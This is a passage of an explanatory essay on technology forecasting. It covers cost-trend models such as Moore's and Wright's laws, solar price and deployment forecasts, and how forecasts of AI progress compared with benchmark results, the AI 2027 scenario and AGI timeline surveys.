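Hit rates also leave out whatever a futurist never mentioned. Scientific American notes that Asimov failed to foresee the Internet, but that omission doesn't lower any percentage in Arb's table. Clarke called such omissions failures of imagination, and they all make the future look less different from the present than it turns out to be. Counting them would therefore move the futurists' record some way back towards underestimating change, though nobody knows how far, because there is no list of everything they could have predicted. Somebody had usually predicted the developments they missed. In 1946, for example, the science-fiction writer Murray Leinster published a story about networked home computers that answer almost any question, but it was one story among thousands, and readers then had no way to tell which to believe.

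The 2013 study by Fye, Mullins and colleagues suggests that different forecasting methods suit different questions. Expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, regardless of date, while forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate about timing.

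## Statistical forecasts of technology costs

Forecasters can extend a measured trend by fitting a formula to past data and accepting the result, which leaves less room for intuition about how fast change should happen. Costs suit this method because people record them for almost everything, so researchers can compare products as different as transistors and milk.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

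Gordon Moore originally predicted the number of transistors on a chip. Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology gets cheaper by a constant percentage each year, however much of it people make. After *t* years the cost is *p₀e^(μt)*, where *p₀* is the starting cost and μ, the drift, is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The logarithm of the cost then falls in a straight line. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

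Wright's law is named after Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who in 1936 studied the cost of building aeroplanes. Under this law, the cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. If the thousandth aeroplane costs $100,000 and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the two-thousandth costs $80,000 and the four-thousandth $64,000. If the factory closes for five years, the cost stays the same, whereas under Moore's law it would keep falling. Economists also call this relationship an experience curve. The Ford Model T followed it quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

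*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated both rates for 51 technologies. The table converts four of its results into percentages.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Time for cumulative production to double | Fall in cost per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.2 years | 44% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 2.2 years | 23% |
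| Polystyrene | 6% | 3.2 years | 11% |
| Danish wind turbines | 4% | 1.9 years | 5% |

Production of solar modules and wind turbines grew about equally fast, but solar modules became cheaper much faster. A forecaster therefore has to measure the rate of cost decline for each technology separately.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. If it doubles every 2.2 years and each doubling cuts the cost by 23%, the cost falls by about 11% a year, and nobody can tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. Cumulative production usually grows smoothly, because one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. In tests by Lafond and colleagues, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which a forecaster would have to guess.

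The difference matters to a government considering a subsidy. Early purchases make a technology cheaper sooner if production lowers costs, but the government can wait if costs simply fall with time. Lafond and colleagues caution that nobody has established that production causes costs to fall, since people also buy more of a technology when it gets cheaper.

### Farmer and Lafond's model

A trend line alone gives no idea how far wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, dealt with this by adding chance to Moore's law. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by the drift plus a random shock:

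log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation is *K*, the yearly volatility. Each shock is permanent, so if a shortage of silicon makes solar modules 10% more expensive, the next year's change starts from the higher price. Forecasters who fit a straight line through all the data assume instead that the price will soon return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that treating shocks as permanent gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead.

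Future shocks are as likely to raise the cost as to lower it, so the forecast for *h* years ahead ignores them:

forecast log cost = present log cost + μ × *h*

The forecaster estimates μ as the average yearly change over the past *m* years. In its simplest form, the variance of the forecast error (its average squared size) is

*K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year adds one, and the variances of independent shocks add up, which gives *K*² × *h*. The second term comes from error in the forecaster's estimate of the drift. An average of *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and projecting it *h* years ahead multiplies any error by *h* and its variance by *h*². Once the horizon is longer than the record, the second term is larger.

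Suppose a hypothetical technology has a drift of −0.10 a year, a *K* of 0.15 and 20 years of data. Over ten years, its log cost should fall by 1, taking the cost to 37% of today's level. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or about 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. Going 1.96 standard deviations either way on the log scale gives an approximate 95% range of 12% to 115% of today's cost.

| Years ahead | Central forecast (today = 100) | Approximate 95% range |
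| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 67 to 122 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 to 126 |
| 10 | 37 | 12 to 115 |
| 20 | 14 | 2 to 87 |

A planner who is told only "37%" would not know that the cost has about a 4% chance of being higher in ten years than it is today. By year 20, even the top of the range is below today's cost, because the drift adds up faster than the errors do. (The calculation treats *K* as known. When the forecaster has to estimate it, the expected variance grows by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 1.12 here but 2 with only five yearly changes.)

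### The test on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household appliances and beer. For each year in a technology's record, they used only the six most recent annual costs to forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but at every horizon they were about twice as large as predicted. The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, whereas real shocks tend to be followed by similar ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a parameter for the share of each shock that repeats in the following year. When they set it to 0.63, the predicted spread of errors closely matched the actual spread.

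They chose 0.63 because it gave that match. When they estimated the parameter from the individual cost records instead, the average was about 0.25, a value that makes the predicted errors too small. The good fit is therefore partly a result of how they chose the parameter, although a single number could easily have failed to fit all 20 horizons. In the invented example, using 0.63 widens the ten-year range from 12–115% to about 8–169% and raises the chance of a cost increase from 4% to 10%.

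Forecasts up to 11 years ahead were not detectably too high or too low. Beyond that, the formula slightly overestimated progress, though few records are long enough to test this. If the evolutionary argument is right, human intuition should underestimate progress instead. Experts, however, have overestimated it by more than the formula did. For several decades, their forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

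### Technologies with good data

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, such as crude oil, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. They decided which to drop using each technology's whole record, including the years the model would have to forecast, but someone with six years of data can't know which technologies will keep improving. The test may therefore have excluded products that got cheaper for six years and then steadily more expensive, whose progress the model would have badly overestimated.

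Many of the remaining records are for chemicals and come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. They end just before the 1973 oil crisis made the raw materials for plastics much more expensive, so the model wasn't tested on that shock. Farmer and Lafond repeated the test on random halves of their technologies and got similar results, which shows that no small group of products was responsible for the findings. But repeating the test this way can't correct a bias that runs through the whole collection, and Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warn of a "strong sample bias".

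Unlike the technologies in the test, the vast majority have had roughly constant inflation-adjusted costs, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022). Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, because better extraction methods have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. For such technologies, a no-change forecast is hard to beat, and the model's forecast would be nearly the same because their drift is close to zero. The test supports the narrower claim that when a technology has been getting cheaper, its past rate of decline is a good guide to the next decade.

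### Solar power

In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Few expert projections allowed for such a decline to continue. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections, by nine teams of energy modellers, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, or about 23% over the decade, and no projection reached 6% a year. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade.

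The modellers used computers to do the compounding, and many of their models already included Wright's law. But they had added limits by hand, such as a floor on the cost of solar power, and real costs repeatedly fell below the floors. In this, the modellers resembled people who calculate exponential growth correctly and then distrust the result. But they also had a technical reason for the limits. Their models are designed to find the cheapest energy supply, and without limits would have projected a switch to solar faster than anyone could build it. The modellers also presented their figures as consequences of particular assumptions, not as forecasts.

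According to Way and colleagues, a forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010 using Wright's law was far more accurate than any of the models. Extending the long-run trend would still have predicted too small a fall. At a drift of −0.10, the cost falls to 37% of its starting value in ten years, whereas it actually fell to about 20%. That figure lies within the range in the invented example, which uses the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules.

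Way and colleagues' own forecasts run to 2050. In their fastest scenario, solar installations keep growing at somewhat below their historical rate for about a decade and then level off, which gives a 95% range of roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour for solar electricity in 2050. These forecasts assume a certain amount of deployment, and the tests on past data used the deployment that really occurred, so anyone predicting the cost of solar power in a particular year has to forecast deployment too.

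Forecasters have erred in both directions on deployment. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, underestimated solar installations for many years. In successive editions of its *World Energy Outlook*, it forecast that yearly installations would level off, but they kept rising. Even its 2014 scenario for rapid growth in renewables had solar panels supplying only 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar's share had already passed 8% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

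Farmer and Lafond made the opposite error in an appendix, where they extrapolated solar energy's past growth of 42.5% a year. On that trend, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027, which implies about 10% in 2025. Its actual share in 2025 was only 3% or 4%, taking into account that electricity generation uses roughly 40% of the world's primary energy. They had called the calculation "only an extrapolation" and warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path.

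Then installations fell. Forecasts for 2026 show how quickly expectations changed.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | New solar capacity expected in 2026 (gigawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BloombergNEF, a research firm | Early 2025 | 753 |
| BloombergNEF | December 2025 | 649 |
| SolarPower Europe, an industry association | June 2026 | 612 |
| BloombergNEF | October 2026 | 584 |
| BloombergNEF | November 2026 | 556 |
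| IEA | November 2026 | 547 |

The earlier BloombergNEF figures come from pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), and SolarPower Europe's from RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. The two latest forecasts appear in Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). By the IEA's count, installations were down 14% from 634 gigawatts in 2025, the first fall in more than a decade. Other counts for 2025 range from 605 to 664 gigawatts. The IEA had expected only a slight slowdown, according to pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

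The main cause was a change of rules in China, which installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. Producers there now have to sell their electricity on the open market, at much lower prices than before. BloombergNEF also thinks several large markets are becoming saturated, and solar plants there have to switch off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid. The analytics firm GlobalData, quoted in pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026), blames policy in a few large countries and sees no weakening in solar's fundamentals. Forecasts for 2030 reflect the same disagreement. The IEA expects 632 gigawatts of new capacity that year, about as much as in 2025, while SolarPower Europe expects 864.

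The slowdown in solar production could finally show whether Moore's law or Wright's law forecasts costs better. The world had about 3,000 gigawatts of solar capacity at the start of 2026, and the IEA expects another 3,600 from 2026 to 2031, as Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. At that pace, cumulative production would take about five years to double, instead of a little over two. Over those five years, modules would become about 23% cheaper under Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, and about 45% cheaper under Moore's law, which ties it to time.

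### When exponentials flatten

The usual objection to extending any trend is that exponential growth always ends in an S-curve. Growth in solar installations may now be slowing in this way, as growth in British coal did after Jevons made his projection. But people raised the same objection to solar forecasts twenty years ago, when most of the growth in installations was still to come.

The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling. In the standard mathematical version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A technology that starts out growing 40% a year still grows 38% a year at a twentieth of its ceiling, and 20% at half. The initial two-point drop is too small to detect in real data. The yearly growth of cumulative solar production, for instance, has had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

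*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who dismiss AI forecasts on the grounds that exponential trends eventually flatten into S-curves, or sigmoids. Alexander accepts that every exponential trend must end, but denies that this is a reason to expect a given trend to end now. His examples include the *World Energy Outlook*'s solar projections and the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine. Each generation improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since an American SR-71 spy plane set it in 1976.

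In 1939 a German propeller aircraft set a speed record of 755 kilometres an hour. An engineer who said then that propeller aircraft were close to their limit would have been right, since the record for piston engines stood for another thirty years. Applying the same conclusion to all aircraft would have been badly wrong, because jets raised the overall record more than fourfold. In 1976, however, extrapolating the trend would have been a larger mistake than predicting a limit. The record had grown by about 4% a year since the end of 1945, and another fifty years at that rate would have brought it to about 28,000 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

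Alexander thinks the best way to date the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. An engineer could have worked out the limits of the last engines, and an economist could have seen that no government would pay for faster ones. He thinks forecasters who lack such knowledge should use Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has so far. The reasoning is that an observer who arrives at a random moment in a trend's life is as likely to be in its first half as in its second. If a trend has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is *T*/(*T* + *t*). Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so under Lindy's law the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

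The rule is a sensible correction for people who always expect a trend to end next year, but its forecast depends on when we say the trend began. The official airspeed record dates from 1906, so in 1976 the rule would have given it an even chance of continuing to rise for another 70 years, or another 31 if we counted only the jet age. The record has not risen since. One failure doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but the rule also assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life. That assumption is doubtful because people tend to notice a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its life.

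The objection applies less to costs than to deployment. Solar power can't supply more than all of the world's energy, but there is no comparable limit on how cheap a solar module can become. Materials must set some minimum cost, but modellers have repeatedly estimated it too high. Under Wright's law, the yearly fall in cost should still slow when production slows. Way and colleagues mention some evidence that technologies keep improving at the old rate even after their markets are full, in which case Moore's law would predict costs better.

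### Costs, inventions and consequences

The cost formula forecasts progress without identifying the improvements behind it. Nobody in 1980 could have listed the changes in factories and materials that would make solar modules cheaper over the next 33 years, but their cost fell at a fairly steady average rate. Popper's argument does not rule out this kind of prediction.

Statistical forecasts of a technology's costs require data on its past costs. Farmer and Lafond used at least six years of costs for each forecast, so their method could not have predicted the transistor before anyone had built one. Even a few years of data may not be enough. When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on the electrolysers that make hydrogen from water, the forecasts were less accurate than those for solar, wind or batteries and had much wider ranges, because the cost record was short and erratic.

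A cost forecast also leaves out most of what people will do with a cheap technology. Someone who knew in 2013 exactly how cheap solar modules would become could have expected people to install a great many of them. But they could not have inferred from the price that grids would have more power at midday than they could use, or that China would change its electricity market and cut its installations by about a third in a single year.

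## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Researchers measure AI progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score each new system. New scores come out every few months, so forecasters learn within a year or two how accurate their predictions were. In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organized one of the first contests of this kind. Professional forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected the top score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

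In a forecasting contest that ran until 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in short-range forecasting tournaments) underestimated AI progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), results on benchmarks such as MATH fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", meaning the forecasters had considered such high scores very unlikely. But MATH was only about five months old when the contest opened, so they had almost no past scores to extrapolate from.

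### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts on AI and other subjects from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related risks. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. Four of those 38 were about what AI systems would be able to do, and the table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

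| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because improvements in the same family of language models raised all of the scores. Anyone who failed to foresee those improvements would have been wrong about all four, so the table shows something closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the forecasts as if the outcomes were independent would therefore make the chance of all four look too small, at about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI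 released ChatGPT.

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median climate expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median climate expert 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their errors were smaller on AI but larger on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

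Individual participants did not beat simple no-change forecasts or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. However, a no-change forecast would have failed badly on the four AI outcomes. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than their individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecasts, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

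The organizers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. But participants' accuracy so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so the results give no reason yet to prefer either figure.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The wording of questions also affected estimates of extinction risk, which were lower by a factor of about a million when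 members of the public gave odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. It found most of its 421 respondents through the social network X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

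| Measure | Latest value when the survey ran | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
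| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on OSWorld, but their largest error on a benchmark was on Cybench. Some respondents thought Cybench was a hard test and didn't extend the trend in its scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, because a system that wins hacking competitions might also help criminals. This second group misjudged companies' incentives, and better calculations wouldn't have corrected that.

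The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. These respondents understood that revenue was compounding but chose too low a rate.

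Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its danger rating from medium to high for models helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did so during the year. According to Epoch AI, many respondents had doubted that a model could devise a truly new threat, and they seem to have been right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and they underestimated that possibility.

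The survey seems to contradict the tournament, in which forecasters were badly surprised by AI. Much of the difference could come from recruitment. The AI Digest reached people who already followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast, so they were likely to do well in a year of rapid progress. If progress had stalled, they might have done worse than the superforecasters. The survey respondents also had an easier task, because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three and had seen two years of progress since ChatGPT.

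Comparing respondents within the survey partly avoids this problem. Those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but their forecasts were about as accurate. If optimism about AI alone explained the good results, the most optimistic respondents should have done best.

### AI 2027 and its changing grades

Even people who expect fast AI progress can overestimate it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than humans by the end of the year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. Lifland's own median for an AI that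 codes better than people was 2030.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It compared the pace of progress on each measure with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress on the measured quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted.

One of the largest shortfalls was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The group thought most of its descriptions were also accurate. AI agents that could order food or fill in spreadsheets appeared in 2025 and had trouble attracting users, as the scenario had predicted.

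The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to stop them from dominating. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A graph published with the scenario also plotted the group's model incorrectly. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but 1.04 times the pace in the intended model.

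*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. Progress may have caught up a little, but the AI Futures Project had also dropped some old predictions from the list, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. The biggest error was now in public attention, which was forecast to rise much more than the chosen opinion survey showed. The group suspects it picked a poor measure, since people were clearly talking about AI more than they had a year earlier.

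The August update also contains a simple model that shows how sensitive these dates are. It estimates when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Suppose AI makes programmers *u* times as fast. The model assumes the gain, *u* − 1, doubles at regular intervals until *u* reaches 20. Kokotajlo thought *u* was about 2 and the gain doubled every five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

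| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Date when the speed-up reaches 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months (based on surveys of Anthropic's staff) | November 2027 |
| 4 (average answer of Anthropic's staff in April) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Every row uses the same formula, but the forecasts differ by more than two years because nobody has measured the speed-up well. Programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the lowest figure comes from a study whose designers thought it was biased downwards. The group was encouraged that two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates, but acknowledged that its authors might have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

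### The reversal of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a study of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

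Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of AI 2027. In February that contribution had been one of the measures furthest behind. All the authors now expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Lifland's median forecast had previously been about 2030. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given acceleration like this only about a 4% chance.

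Other specialists had also expected less. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR is right, the people who had worked hardest to model this kind of acceleration underestimated it. Mowshowitz thinks they should have updated months earlier, because AI companies had been describing the acceleration in public. He still puts the chance that AI will replace human AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

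Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed much of the analysis before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help competitors go faster. The evidence from publicly released models fits a single jump in ability in 2026 about as well as a lasting rise in the rate of progress, so the case for a lasting rise depends largely on unreleased models.

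In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration feeds on itself, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her extrapolation starts from an estimate that could be 1.3 or 3, and small differences in a self-reinforcing rate soon become large ones. In METR's own update later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

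### Dates for general AI

Most people who forecast AI give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In February 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*. At the end of 2024, those years were 2027 and 2031. The median forecast on a separate Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" moved from around 2027 in early 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026, so the expected arrival was about as far away as before.

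The later date is partly a forecast of when someone will build a single system that meets every criterion and choose to test it, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people had overestimated AI. To count as weakly general, the system must do well on a mathematics exam and a language test, learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and pass a conversation test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a competition last held in 2019.

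Some forecasts were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several, including Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but none did. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that AGI would arrive by the end of the year, defining it as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

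Specialists' dates tend to be much later, and they change a lot with the question. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date in the previous year's survey. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The questions differ, but a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job.

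In the Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey of its expert panel, from spring 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, these dates are two decades later than those in AI 2027, and nobody can check either set against results yet.

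### Whether to extrapolate AI trends

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued for extrapolation in the widely read *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He argued that people who notice AI making mistakes conclude that it won't soon do the work well, much as people who saw few coronavirus cases in early 2020 dismissed the epidemic. He instead extended the trend in METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and he predicted that AI would be able to work by itself for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

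He was right by METR's measure. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it completes tasks of that length half the time. Others had expected a shorter horizon. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that his January estimate of the time horizon already looked clearly too low by early March.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work, because a test needs a clear way to tell success from failure. He cites data from OpenAI and Google showing that their AI systems handle much shorter tasks in practice. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could do with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. A forecast can therefore match a benchmark without accurately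 predicting how AI performs in real work. However, Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

Extrapolation also did well in a smaller case. The benchmark ForecastBench scores AI systems on predicting real events and compares them with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best AI and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in about 15 months. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, give or take about a year.

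Human forecasters expected AI to take longer to win. The median superforecaster on the institute's panel expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The superforecasters gave the earliest median date, although they had been the most cautious about AI in the 2022 tournament.

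AI probably already forecasts as well as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute warns that it is comparing new AI systems with human forecasts made in 2024, which requires a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It points out that professional forecasters on Metaculus have beaten AI in every quarterly contest.

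Forecasters can extend a trend only for something that AI already does to some degree. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that this makes extrapolation far too cautious over a decade. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It did not include programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images, which people considered important AI abilities by 2025. Someone who extended the trends in Ng's table would have expected only better versions of the 2016 systems.

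Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output in ten years. The calculation assumes that AI can affect 20% of tasks, that automation is profitable for 23% of those, and that it cuts their costs by about 15%. AI would therefore automate 4.6% of all tasks. A 15% cut in costs raises productivity on those tasks by about 17.6%, so the total gain is about 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for better versions of existing language models, but he expects AI to learn many tasks that it cannot yet do.

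Erdil reasons that a machine could do such tasks with about as much computation as the human brain uses, since the brain can do them. AI companies can already match the brain's estimated computing needs, but they still need a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10^45 operations. People have used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations on AI so far, and Erdil expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the total needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, the chance of reaching it by 2030 is 3 out of 15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to account for uncertainty about the model.

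The argument shows how someone could forecast an ability with no track record, but the percentage depends heavily on the assumptions. The upper limit comes from thermodynamics and is weak evidence of how much searching evolution did. Lowering that limit would greatly raise the probability. Erdil thinks 10% is too low, because companies could compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power. He recommends extrapolation for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do fairly well, so he disagrees with Schrittwieser less than his essay's title suggests.

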